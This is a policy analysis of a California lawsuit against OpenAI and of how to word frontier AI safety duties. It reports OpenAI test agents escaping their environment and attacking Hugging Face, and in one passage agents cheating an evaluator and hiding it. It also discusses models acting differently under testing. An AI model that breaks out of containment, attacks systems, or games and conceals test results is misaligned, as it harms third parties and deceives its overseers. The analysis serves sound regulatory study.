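Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it unprecedented. Both can be true, because whether an event was foreseeable depends on how generally one describes it. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but it could argue that it did not foresee hundreds of agents leaving this environment and attacking this company. In ordinary negligence cases, courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the state.

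To prove a nuisance, the state may have to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. The appeals court in California's lead paint case required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted their paint. The phrase "ignored or missed" matters here because OpenAI knew of the danger if its staff saw the warning signs and ignored them, but may only have been careless if they missed them.

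OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is also an argument about whether its safeguards were adequate. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI did what its competitors did, that is some evidence that its precautions were reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In a famous 1932 case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboats carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

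OpenAI could use the nonprofits' claim that nobody can reliably control these systems to argue that no better safeguard existed. The state could answer that a company without a reliable safeguard should not have run the test on a system from which the agents could reach the internet.

### Nineteen years over lead paint

*People v. ConAgra*, California's best-known precedent for a large public nuisance claim, took 19 years. Local governments sued paint manufacturers for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

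| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Santa Clara County sues | |
| 2006 | An appeals court revives the nuisance claim after a trial judge had dismissed it | |
| 2010 | The state Supreme Court settles a dispute about paying the governments' outside lawyers | |
| January 2014 | Judgment against ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams | $1.15 billion |
| November 2017 | An appeals court limits the judgment to homes built before 1951 | To be recalculated |
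| September 2018 | The trial court recalculates | $409 million |
| July 2019 | The companies settle | $305 million |

The manufacturers ended up paying about 27% of the original judgment. They didn't need a stay of a regulator's decision, because they were under no order to pay anything for nearly 14 years. The parties spent most of the first six years disputing whether the law covered such a claim, and a new use of nuisance law against an AI developer could start with the same dispute.

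Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI should move faster than the lead paint case because it concerns one company's recent conduct. The lead paint trial concerned advertising from the early 20th century and homes in ten cities and counties. California's UCL case against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh may be a better guide. The state sued in May 2016, won $344 million at trial in January 2020 and kept $302 million on appeal in 2022. In February 2023, the US Supreme Court refused to hear the case. At that pace, the OpenAI case would end in August 2033, compared with 2046 at the pace of the lead paint case.

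### Penalties and the value of an order

The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Florida's law allows up to $10,000. The total depends mostly on what counts as one violation, which the UCL does not define.

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum for both defendants | Time for OpenAI to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
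| One agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | 37 minutes |
| One hostile action | 17,600 | $88 million | 15 hours |
| One Californian misled about safety (supposing a million) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 5 weeks |

(The last column uses OpenAI's revenue rate of $50 billion a year.) In the mesh case, the courts imposed a $1,250 penalty for each misleading communication, so the claim that OpenAI misled people could cost the company far more than the attack itself. But the judge can set a lower penalty per violation, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines makes the largest totals unlikely.

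An order to change conduct could matter more than most of these sums. Suppose a new model would add $12 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue, and a court requires a safety review that delays it by a month. The delay would cost about $1 billion in revenue, and the same would happen with the next model. OpenAI's own pause in training its most capable models lasted from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, but the experimental models were not yet on sale, so the two sides could argue at length about what those profits were.

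OpenAI could argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it has already improved its safeguards. California judges normally issue one only if the conduct is likely to continue or happen again, and the 80 incidents are the state's best evidence that it is. If the judge issues an injunction, OpenAI can challenge its wording. An order to use "adequate" safeguards would be too vague to enforce, like the order in LabMD's case, so the state would need to ask for specific measures, such as continuously monitoring every test and disconnecting it from the internet.

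An injunction's wording also affects whether it applies during an appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to take new action, but usually not one that only forbids something. OpenAI could argue that an order to install a monitoring system should be suspended until the appeal ends. The state would do better to ask for a ban on testing dangerous models without a monitoring system, although judges consider an order's practical effect as well as its wording.

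## How often companies appeal, how long it takes and who wins

Most of the disputes described so far are well known because a company refused to give in. Figures covering every fine in a given period show how typical such disputes are. The best records come from European competition law, which has produced hundreds of appeals.

### EU competition fines

*Cartel Cases and the Cartel Enforcement Process in the European Union 2001-2015* (Hellwig and Hüschelrath, 2016) covers 90 cases in which the European Commission fined 600 groups of companies for running cartels, which are agreements between competitors to fix prices or share out customers. Of these groups, 296 (49%) challenged their fines in the General Court. The court had decided 273 of the challenges, and 44% of those succeeded at least in part. Of 84 further appeals to the Court of Justice, 14% succeeded. Appealing cut fines by an average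 of 17%, or about €6 million on the average fine of €36 million.

Secret price-fixing is among the clearest violations of competition law. Companies evidently appeal in large numbers even when the rule is clear, perhaps because the size of the fine depends on vaguer terms such as "gravity".

The share of groups that appealed fell from 60% for fines imposed in 2001–2010 to 21% for those imposed in 2011–2015. In 2008 the Commission began offering a 10% discount to cartel members that admitted liability and gave up some procedural rights. Hellwig et al. estimated that this discount reduced appeals by about 53%.

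*Some statistics to feed the debate on the checks and balances* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2010) reports that the General Court completely cancelled nine cartel decisions between 2006 and 2009, and that the Commission later adopted all nine again, with fines. A complete victory may therefore only gain a company time, as happened with Intel when the Commission fined it again.

In *Mapping Reversals*, Schrepel and Parrish (2025) counted the Court of Justice's judgments on cartels and abuse of dominance from November 2014 to November 2024. The Commission lost at least part of 30 of the 122 cases. In half of those, it lost purely on procedure, for example because it had violated a company's rights during the investigation. Clearer wording in the prohibition would not have prevented those defeats.

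| Court and period | Cases | How often the challenge succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| General Court, cartel judgments, 1995–2005 | 226 | 62% |
| General Court, cartel judgments, 2006–2009 | 56 | 43% |
| General Court, cartel fines imposed in 2001–2015 | 273 | 44% |
| Court of Justice, cartel fines imposed in 2001–2015 | 84 | 14% |
| Court of Justice, all antitrust judgments, 2014–2024 | 122 | 25% (Commission lost at least in part) |

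In Hellwig and Hüschelrath's data, General Court reviews lasted an average of 51 months, as long as the Commission's own investigations. The court has since become faster. Its competition judgments took an average of 42.6 months in 2024 and 32.5 months in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*, 2026). Cases at the Court of Justice lasted an average of 16.7 months in 2025, but that figure covers all subjects, not just competition (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026).

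The investigation adds to this time. PYMNTS cites a Commission study which found that decisions prohibiting a company's conduct take 45 months on average. Adding the three averages gives nearly eight years from the start of an investigation to the final judgment. This total is rough because each average covers a different set of cases, but it suggests that Google Shopping, at almost 14 years, was unusually slow.

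Losing parties also appeal competition judgments more often than other judgments. From 2021 to 2025, they appealed 56% of the General Court's competition decisions to the Court of Justice, compared with 29% of its decisions on all subjects. These appeals seldom change the result. In 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed 11 of the 12 competition appeals it closed and removed the other from its register.

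A stay often helps a company more than a lower fine, but stays are rare in the EU. In 2025 the General Court dealt with 39 applications for interim measures, which include requests to suspend a decision. It granted one, in a dispute over public procurement, and dismissed 28. The other ten ended without a ruling on their merits. The court also rarely allows a fast procedure. Between 2021 and 2025 it granted 11 requests and refused 85, so ByteDance's eight-month case against its DMA designation was an exception.

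### UK appeals

British companies can contest most decisions under the Competition Act on the merits (Competition Appeal Tribunal's *About the Tribunal*). Even so, companies challenged fewer than 30% of the UK decisions open to appeal between May 2004 and April 2021, compared with 66% in the Czech Republic, according to Brook and Rodger's *Comparative report* (2024). These figures are estimates, partly because some authorities do not publish all their decisions.

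The consultancy Oxera questioned the view of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that appeals were to blame for slow enforcement. Its *Are competition appeals taking too long* (2020) counted 51 decisions in which Britain's main competition authorities had found an infringement, and stressed that not all of them led to appeals. *UK competition law enforcement*, an analysis of 164 investigations by the law firm CMS, reports that the number of appeals on substance and on the level of fines has been growing.

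Brook and Rodger point out that a low appeal rate may mean an authority makes good decisions, but it may also mean that the authority targets small companies, settles too readily or works in a system where nobody expects the courts to overrule it. They also suggest that Bulgarian companies appeal often partly because lawyers' and court fees there are low compared with the fines.

New regulators can expect more challenges than established ones. Brook and Rodger cite research by William Kovacic and Marianela López-Galdós, which found that new competition authorities spend at least a decade defending almost every important part of their powers. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so many early lawsuits would not by themselves show that the AI Act is badly written.

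Most of the UK's information rights appeals concern freedom of information requests, so their overall success rate would be a poor guide to appeals about data security. The three appeals against security fines described earlier are far too few to give a reliable rate.

### Irish fines imposed and collected

Ireland's data protection regulator publishes a table of its fines, which makes it possible to see who appeals. By 20 April 2026 it had imposed 35 fines totalling €4.04 billion (Data Protection Commission's *Fines*). It had collected 21 of them, or 60%, but they came to only €20.1 million, about 0.5% of the money. (Business Recorder's figure, given earlier, was slightly lower.)

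| Status in April 2026 | Number of fines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1m |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018m |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1m |

The gap exists because the regulator cannot collect a fine during an appeal, as in WhatsApp's case, and even an unchallenged fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it. A company has 28 days to appeal (The Irish Times, *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech*, 2026). The uncollected billions are therefore not overdue, unlike most of Ofcom's unpaid fines.

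Large technology platforms received 13 of the 35 fines and are appealing 11 of them. The other 22 went to organisations such as banks, councils, universities and charities. Only one of those fines, against a government department, is under appeal, and nearly all of these organisations have paid.

The same data protection law, with the same vague terms and right of appeal, applied to all 35 fines, so the wording alone can't explain why the platforms appealed so much more often. The size of the fine is a better explanation. The platforms' contested fines range from €5.5 million to €1.2 billion, while no other organisation was fined more than €750,000. Wealth probably matters less than it appears to, since Bank of Ireland could afford good lawyers but paid fines of €750,000 and €463,000, and Meta paid one of €17 million.

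### Why the win rate hides how vague a law is

A regulator can lose often even under a clear law, so how often companies win is a poor measure of vagueness. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Going to court is expensive, so when both sides can predict the result, they usually settle. The cases that reach a judge are mostly those where the two sides disagree about who will win, and these are close whether the law is clear or vague.

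Suppose 100 disputes arise under a 72-hour reporting deadline and another 100 under a duty of reasonable care. The right outcome is in doubt in only a few of the deadline disputes, but in most of the reasonable-care disputes. The company pays when it is clearly in the wrong, and the regulator drops the case when the company is clearly in the right, so only the doubtful disputes go to court. Each side wins half of those.

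| | 72-hour deadline | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Company clearly in the wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Company clearly in the right | 45 | 20 |
| Doubtful | 10 | 60 |
| Company's wins in court | 5 of 10 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Company's wins if those clearly in the wrong also appeal | 5 of 55 (9%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |

Companies win half their cases under each law, although six times as many disputes have an uncertain outcome under the duty of care. Counting lawsuits would reveal this difference only if we also knew how many disputes ended without a lawsuit, and nobody keeps a full record of those.

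In the last row, companies benefit from delay, so those that expect to lose also appeal. This lowers the companies' win rate under both laws, even though the wording hasn't changed. A low win rate can therefore mean either that the law is clear or that appealing costs little.

Priest and Klein expected a win rate near 50% only under certain conditions, mainly that both sides are equally well informed and have equal stakes. A frontier developer that cares about precedent has more at stake than the immediate fine. It would settle its weak cases and litigate its strong ones, so it would tend to win more than half of the cases it litigates.

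In Schrepel and Parrish's count, the Commission lost at least part of 24 of the 96 cases that concerned only anticompetitive agreements, such as cartels, but only one of the 11 that concerned only abuse of dominance, a much vaguer term. Comparing these win rates could be misleading, because the Commission may choose its abuse cases more carefully and 11 cases are very few. The count also leaves out cases that ended in the General Court, such as Qualcomm's successful challenge.

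### Whether richer companies win more

Galanter argued that repeat players with money have an advantage in court. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues tested this in 1987 on a century of cases from 16 American state supreme courts. They found that the stronger party did better, but only by about five percentage points. A developer may not be the stronger party against a regulator.

Evidence on EU cartel fines suggests that resources affect who appeals more than who wins. Among 467 groups of companies that the European Commission fined between 2000 and 2012, a group's size and financial condition affected how likely it was to appeal, but not how likely it was to succeed. The size of the fine, together with other features of the case, affected both.

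Expensive lawyers may still improve a company's chances despite that result. Rich companies may appeal weaker cases because they can afford to lose them. If their lawyers win some cases that other companies would have lost, the two effects could cancel out and leave an ordinary success rate.

### Accounting rules and shareholder lawsuits

Accounting offers a more direct comparison of rules and standards, because American law contains both. Some accounting requirements are very detailed, with numerical cut-offs and many exceptions. Others require judgment, such as whether a company facing a lawsuit is likely enough to lose that it should record the expected cost.

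Lawyers had made opposite predictions about whether detailed rules lead to more litigation. Such rules might protect a company that follows them, or they might give shareholders a list of violations to look for. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler tested this in *Rules-based accounting standards and litigation* (2012), using 353 class actions that shareholders brought between 1996 and 2005. In 189 of them, the company had corrected its accounts and admitted an error (University of Iowa, *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation*, 2013).

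The researchers also collected 84 corrections that had not led to a lawsuit. They scored each accounting requirement from zero to four, with one point each for cut-offs, exceptions, guidance and detail. According to the finance magazine CFO, the requirement on possible future losses scored zero and the one on leases scored four.

Companies that had broken the more detailed rules were less likely to be sued, but once a lawsuit had started, the type of requirement made no measurable difference to the outcome. The researchers think detailed rules lead to fewer lawsuits because shareholders have to prove that the company misstated its accounts deliberately. A company can plausibly say it made an innocent mistake when a rule runs to hundreds of pages, whereas outsiders can more easily second-guess its judgment when the requirement is a broad principle.

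An AI law might not give developers the same protection. The EU AI Act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional violations, so an honest mistake about a complicated rule could still be punished. Also, shareholders were suing companies in these lawsuits, the reverse of most of those described so far. A vague duty may make a developer easier to sue but also give it more to argue on appeal.

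The researchers also could not observe complaints that shareholders' lawyers dropped before filing, or tell whether broader principles would have led to fewer errors in the first place. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler later acknowledged in *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in US GAAP* that it is hard to separate the detail of a rule from the complexity of the transaction it covers. Leases, for example, may need long rules because they are complicated. Some requirements also depend heavily on judgment but lead to few lawsuits. In *Fair Value Accounting Standards and Securities Litigation*, Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues found a relatively low risk of lawsuits over fair value accounting, in which companies estimate what their assets would sell for.

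### Isolating the effect of vague wording

In a 2018 experiment, Constantine Boussalis, Yuval Feldman and Henry Smith isolated the effect of a duty's wording by giving participants either specific or vague instructions for an editing task. Specific instructions combined with monitoring improved both compliance and the quality of the work. This supports precise drafting where a regulator can check the result. However, the experiment doesn't show how companies contest rules, because the participants had no lawyers, no right of appeal and no product earning money while they argued.

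Evidence from real cases has the opposite weakness, because several things usually vary at once. Factors other than the law itself can have a large effect. The EU's settlement discount, a small reduction in fines in exchange for an admission, roughly halved the number of appeals while the ban on cartels stayed the same.

In the data on 467 groups of companies, the clarity of the Commission's guidelines on fines affected whether a group appealed but not whether it won. The accounting study linked the type of requirement to the number of lawsuits but not to their results. Both findings fit Priest and Klein's theory, in which vagueness changes how many disputes reach a court more than who wins them. Neither study can fully rule out other causes, and neither examined a safety duty.

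A better test would need a legislature to reword a duty without changing the penalties or the right of appeal. Legislatures rarely do this. When the British government replaced "appropriate" with "proportionate" in its digital markets bill, the same amendments gave companies a merits appeal against fines. If those companies sue more often than they would have under the original bill, it will be hard to tell which change caused the increase.

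## Rules and standards for frontier model duties

Legislators have to decide how precisely to word a safety duty without a good experiment to guide them. Much of the academic discussion starts from Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because officials have to research the subject and settle the content before anyone acts. Under a standard, every company has to work out what the law requires, and a court has to work it out again in each dispute. A rule therefore saves work overall when it applies often, since officials do the research once and everybody uses the result. Kaplow added that companies are more likely to follow the law's content under a rule, because they can more easily find out what it is before they act.

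Kaplow treated a law's complexity as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can be as short as "report within 72 hours" or run to hundreds of pages, so a legislature that dislikes long rules can write shorter ones without leaving the content to the courts.

Take a duty to test frontier models before release, with these invented costs in millions of dollars:

| | Rule | Standard |
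|---|---|---|
| Writing the duty, per year | 10 | 1 |
| Working out what it requires, per release | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Resolving each dispute | 1 | 6 |

With ten releases and d disputes a year, the rule costs 12 + d and the standard costs 6 + 6d, in millions of dollars. The standard is cheaper with one dispute, at $12 million against $13 million, but the rule is cheaper with two, at $14 million against $18 million.

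This assumes that officials rewrite the rule once a year. The result changes a lot if they have to do it more often:

| How often officials rewrite the rule | Yearly cost of the rule ($m) | Disputes a year needed to make the rule cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 7 + d | 1 |
| Once a year | 12 + d | 2 |
| Twice a year | 22 + d | 4 |
| Four times a year | 42 + d | 8 |

A reporting deadline rarely needs rewriting, so it belongs near the top of the table. A list of tests for dangerous capabilities belongs near the bottom because it may go out of date within months. The same law can sensibly use a rule for the deadline and a standard for testing.

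The example treats the number of disputes as fixed, but a company that profits from delay can start more of them, and a standard gives it more opportunities to do so. If the rule leads to one dispute a year and the standard to four, the rule costs $23 million and the standard $30 million, even when officials rewrite the rule twice a year. Kaplow also assumes that everyone knows what precautions cost. A developer knows these costs far better than a regulator does, so it can exaggerate them when arguing about what was reasonable.

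The example also leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do. If a badly worded duty allowed one release that caused $1 billion of damage, the damage would far exceed the few million dollars saved on drafting and lawyers.

### Arguments for standards

Standards suit a technology that changes quickly. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* reports that people consider goal-based regulation, which sets an aim and leaves the method open, most suitable for fast-moving and innovative sectors such as financial services. It also finds that regulators rarely use either approach in pure form, because they add guidelines and safe harbours to goals, and exceptions to rules.

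Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed rule would apply to few developers, and a regulator can discuss a standard with each of them.

A company can also satisfy a fixed test while defeating its purpose. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. American regulators could act because the law also had a broader ban on such "defeat devices". A frontier model might behave differently during testing even if its developer never intended it to. During the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., *Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

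Ofer Raban's *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* argues that vague standards may be better than bright-line rules for capitalism and liberalism. Someone who has never read a statute can often guess what a reasonable person would do, but not when a form is due. This advantage matters less for frontier developers, which have lawyers to read the statute.

### Arguments for rules

A developer can read a rule in advance and know whether it is complying. A regulator can often prove a breach of a rule with a few documents, so it can act sooner and is less likely to lose on appeal. A rule also treats companies more equally, because the result depends less on who can hire better experts. And a judge can enforce an order that repeats a precise rule, whereas the judges in LabMD's case thought a court could not enforce an order that only told a company to act reasonably.

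Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a checkable safety commitment should include a named person who is responsible for the decision, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested. "We have strong oversight of our agents" includes none of these. A commitment that includes all four would be "Since 1 March, Maria Lind has had to approve every large training run; she has refused two of 31, and our last shutdown test took four minutes." They ask companies to publish this information voluntarily and leave legislation for later, but a legislature could require the same four things.

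American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Because this threshold is set in advance, nobody has to argue during a crash about whether the fall is serious enough to stop trading. A frontier law could similarly require developers to pause a test if an agent reaches the open internet. But experts disagree about how to measure a model's ability to cause a catastrophe, whereas an exchange can measure a share index exactly.

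### Thresholds that stop tracking danger

Legislators often regulate a measurable proxy when they cannot measure the risk itself. Frontier AI laws use the number of operations in training as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, but this proxy gets worse as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027, an eighth of California's threshold, and would fall below the EU's threshold a year later. The model would still be at least as dangerous, and possibly more so because more people could afford to build it.

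The proxy also becomes too broad over time. As chips become cheaper, companies well behind the leaders will train models above 10^25 operations, and the law will impose its heaviest duties on models that are no longer unusual. Kaplow discussed both problems as the under- and overinclusiveness of rules.

Rules that rely on proxies for effort can fail quickly. If a law requires 500 hours of testing, a developer can have junior staff ask the model easy questions for 500 hours. If it requires a certain score on a published test, the developer can train the model on similar questions.

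Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use computing power mainly as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. That limits the damage from a bad threshold, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork. Regulators still need another way to cover dangerous models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power under the AI Act to designate a model based on its capabilities. The Commission can also change the Act's 10^25 threshold through a delegated act. A developer could challenge either decision, but it would have to contest a particular number or model, which is narrower than contesting what "systemic risk" means.

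### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", and make the law more rule-based as good practices emerge. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers comply, possibly from permanent desks in the companies' offices, and governments would hire people who can judge the results.

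The proposal treats some duties differently from others. After examining nine safety practices, Schuett and colleagues concluded that a law can already specify what information developers must report about their models. They thought requirements for labelling AI-generated material could also be fairly specific, because other fields have standards to adapt. Because the best techniques for preventing misuse keep changing, they preferred that the law set an objective for it, such as a certain level of resistance to users who try to get around a model's safeguards.

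They base the approach on seven assumptions. Four are about knowledge: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators lack expertise and information. The other three are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

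The last two arguments look weaker when we consider lawsuits. The ICO only had to assess DSG Retail's practices, not write rules for them, yet most of its allegations failed on appeal. Frontier developers have the money to cope with uncertain standards, but also to contest them in court. Close supervision would help, because a regulator with staff inside the company would have much better evidence than the ICO had.

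Legislatures can also choose whether to start with principles or rules. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts and later adopted a more principle-based approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for AI regulation, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Starting with principles avoids entrenching ineffective policies. But courts will start interpreting the principles even if the regulator isn't ready to write rules, so a legislature should set a deadline for the first rules.

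The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite thought rules give more certainty than principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. When the conduct is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests, he thought principles give more certainty, because companies can exploit the gaps in a long list of rules. He recommended binding principles backed by non-binding rules, with regulators and companies talking regularly to develop a shared understanding of both.

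Braithwaite drew partly on research into nursing homes. Australian inspectors who applied 31 broad standards agreed with one another more than American inspectors who had hundreds of specific rules did. The Americans could not check every rule, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones.

Tax law similarly combines detailed rules with a general anti-abuse provision, which lets officials disregard a transaction designed to satisfy every rule but with no purpose except avoiding tax. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* calls such provisions notoriously difficult to apply, but arguably essential to public trust in the tax system. It draws on Braithwaite for ways to make them more certain.

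Applied to frontier AI, Braithwaite's approach would prevent a developer from defending a dangerous release by pointing to an outdated test. But developers would have less notice of what the law requires, since a company could run every recommended test and still be in breach. The approach also depends on regular, fairly open conversations, which may be harder to have if a developer expects a lawsuit and sends its lawyers.

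### Testing before release in three versions

A legislature could write the same duty in any of these ways:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rule | At least 30 days before release, a developer must run the tests in the Schedule on the final model and send the regulator the results. It must not release a model that exceeds a limit in the Schedule. |
| Standard | Before release, a developer must take reasonable care to test a model for catastrophic risks. It must not release the model if the remaining risk is unreasonable. |
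| Hybrid | A developer must comply with the Schedule and take reasonable care to find dangers that the scheduled tests miss. Completing those tests counts as reasonable care unless the developer knew of evidence of another serious danger and did not investigate it. The regulator may order a specific further test. |

A company challenging the rule would start with the rule's definitions. It might give 200 business customers a "preview" and say that it has not released anything, or change the model after testing and still call it the same "final" model. It could also challenge the Schedule by arguing that the regulator had no authority to set a limit or no evidence for the number. These disputes can take years, but once a court decides what "release" means, that decision also applies to later models.

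Under a vague standard, a large developer can dispute nearly everything, from the cost of more testing to the likelihood of harm. Winning a case about one model may help it defend the next, but other developers would learn little from its loss, because their models and tests will be different.

The hybrid's weak point is the word "knew". The company could argue that a junior engineer's suspicion was not the company's knowledge. It could also argue that the danger was not "serious". The exception also gives managers a reason to discourage staff from writing down their worries. Changing "knew" to "knew or should have known" would remove that incentive but bring back much of the vagueness. Protecting staff who report dangers would be better.

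Suppose a model passes every scheduled test in English. Two weeks before release, an engineer finds that it gives detailed instructions for making a weapon when asked in Finnish, and reports this in a message. Under the rule, the developer can release the model. Under the standard, the regulator can object, but may have to spend several years proving that a careful developer would have waited. Under the hybrid, the developer loses its protection if nobody follows up on the engineer's message, and the regulator can order a test in 20 languages. The hybrid works best here if the regulator learns of the message in time.

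### Making delay less valuable

However well a rule is worded, a company can still gain from litigation if it can keep earning money from the contested conduct. In the earlier example of a $100 million fine, keeping the order in force during the appeal cuts the company's gain from about $214 million to about $14 million.

The objection is that the regulator may be wrong. Let q be the chance of that, C the company's loss from obeying a mistaken order, and H the public's expected loss if a court suspends a correct one. Keeping the order in force does less harm on average if

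(1 − q)H > qC.

If an order has a 30% chance of being mistaken, and a mistaken order would cost the developer $1 billion, enforcing it before a court reviews it is justified only if delaying a correct order would cause more than about $430 million in harm. An order to stop a model from attacking power grids could easily meet that test, while an order to rewrite a safety report probably would not. A legislature could therefore make orders binding by default and let a court suspend one when the developer shows that it would lose more than the public would gain.

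Faster courts also reduce the gain. In the same example, finishing in one year would cut the value of litigating with the duty suspended from $214 million to about $54 million. But a company could fairly complain about getting six weeks to answer a case that the regulator may have spent two years preparing. A court could instead quickly hear the legal question of what "adequate" means and leave the detailed evidence for later. That would save little time in a case that depends mostly on facts.

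Charging interest on unpaid fines is the easiest reform, although it does little about a suspended duty. Companies can object that they should not have to pay for a slow court. That objection is much weaker if the government also pays interest on fines it returns, as the EU did with Intel, because the company has had the use of the unpaid money while the case was pending.

A safe harbour like Ofcom's gives careful developers less reason to sue, but it may also protect bad practices, especially if developers help to write it. One remedy is to make the protection depend on an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so a safe harbour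 based on today's audits would protect developers partly on the basis of their own claims.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. A safe harbour could likewise end when the developer substantially changes the model. To prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors, the paper recommends standard terms of engagement and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

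Updatable technical rules let a regulator replace an outdated test without new legislation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives Illinois's audit law as an example of what happens without them. The law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but gives no agency explicit power to define these. Updatable rules raise objections about democracy as well as cost. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, noted in a speech that a legislature may choose open-textured standards such as reasonableness, but he also stressed that Parliament is democratic and representative. A regulator that revises the rules four times a year is not a democratic, representative body, and each revision gives companies something new to challenge. A legislature can limit these problems by stating what the rules may cover and requiring a short consultation.

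Legislators can also shift the burden of proof by requiring a developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its model is safe enough. Any doubt then counts against the developer, which holds most of the evidence. Shifting the burden is hard to justify when the state is seeking to punish someone. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence for criminal charges, which can include large regulatory fines. The European Court of Human Rights does allow legal presumptions against the accused within reasonable limits. It would be fairer to require the developer to justify a release but leave the regulator to prove the facts behind a fine.

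### The right to a full hearing

A legislature might want to limit courts to judicial review so that companies cannot reopen the facts, but in Europe human rights law restricts this choice for large fines. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed on the drug company Menarini over diabetes tests. The court treated the fine as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair hearing. An authority may impose such a fine itself, but the company must be able to challenge it in a court with "full jurisdiction", which can overturn the decision on both facts and law.

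Menarini still lost, because the Strasbourg court looked at what the Italian judges actually did. The Italian courts described their review as limited to legality, but they had examined the evidence and whether the fine was proportionate, and they had the power to change the amount. A legislature can therefore keep review fairly narrow on paper, but judges must be free to look closely at the facts when a company faces a heavy fine.

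The judgment leaves more room for orders that protect the public without punishing anyone. The UK's digital markets law fits this division well because it provides merits appeals for fines and judicial review for most other decisions. Ofcom's fines under the Online Safety Act are more open to challenge, because a platform fined 10% of its revenue could argue that judicial review is not enough. The Upper Tribunal could probably avoid a conflict by reviewing such a fine more intensively.

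In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the federal regulator seeks civil penalties. A federal AI agency that imposed its own fines could face a challenge on the same ground.

### The export-control order of June 2026

A state can act quickly when it does not have to prove a breach first. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Lawfare reported in October that the order had affected Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that they returned on 1 July.

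The models were unavailable for 19 days, less time than a company has to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings under the AI Act. Anthropic could hardly have got a final judgment before the restriction ended. Delay therefore favoured the government, because the order applied before any argument would have been heard.

No published standard specified which abilities would trigger such an order. Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and its competitors could not learn from the order how to avoid a similar one. People disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind the decision was. Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have been lawful to use this way.

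A better law could keep suspensions fast. It could let a regulator suspend a model for, say, 14 days if the model shows an ability on a published list, and require a court hearing before any extension. The developer would know the grounds in advance, and a mistaken suspension would cost it two weeks of sales unless a judge extended it. Officials would still need some discretion to act on unlisted dangers, and the short time limit matters most in those cases.

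### Proposals for a federal law

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine broad duties with rules that can be updated. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of developers' safety frameworks. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, and Bullock writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory and general framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would license auditors and receive $100 million a year.

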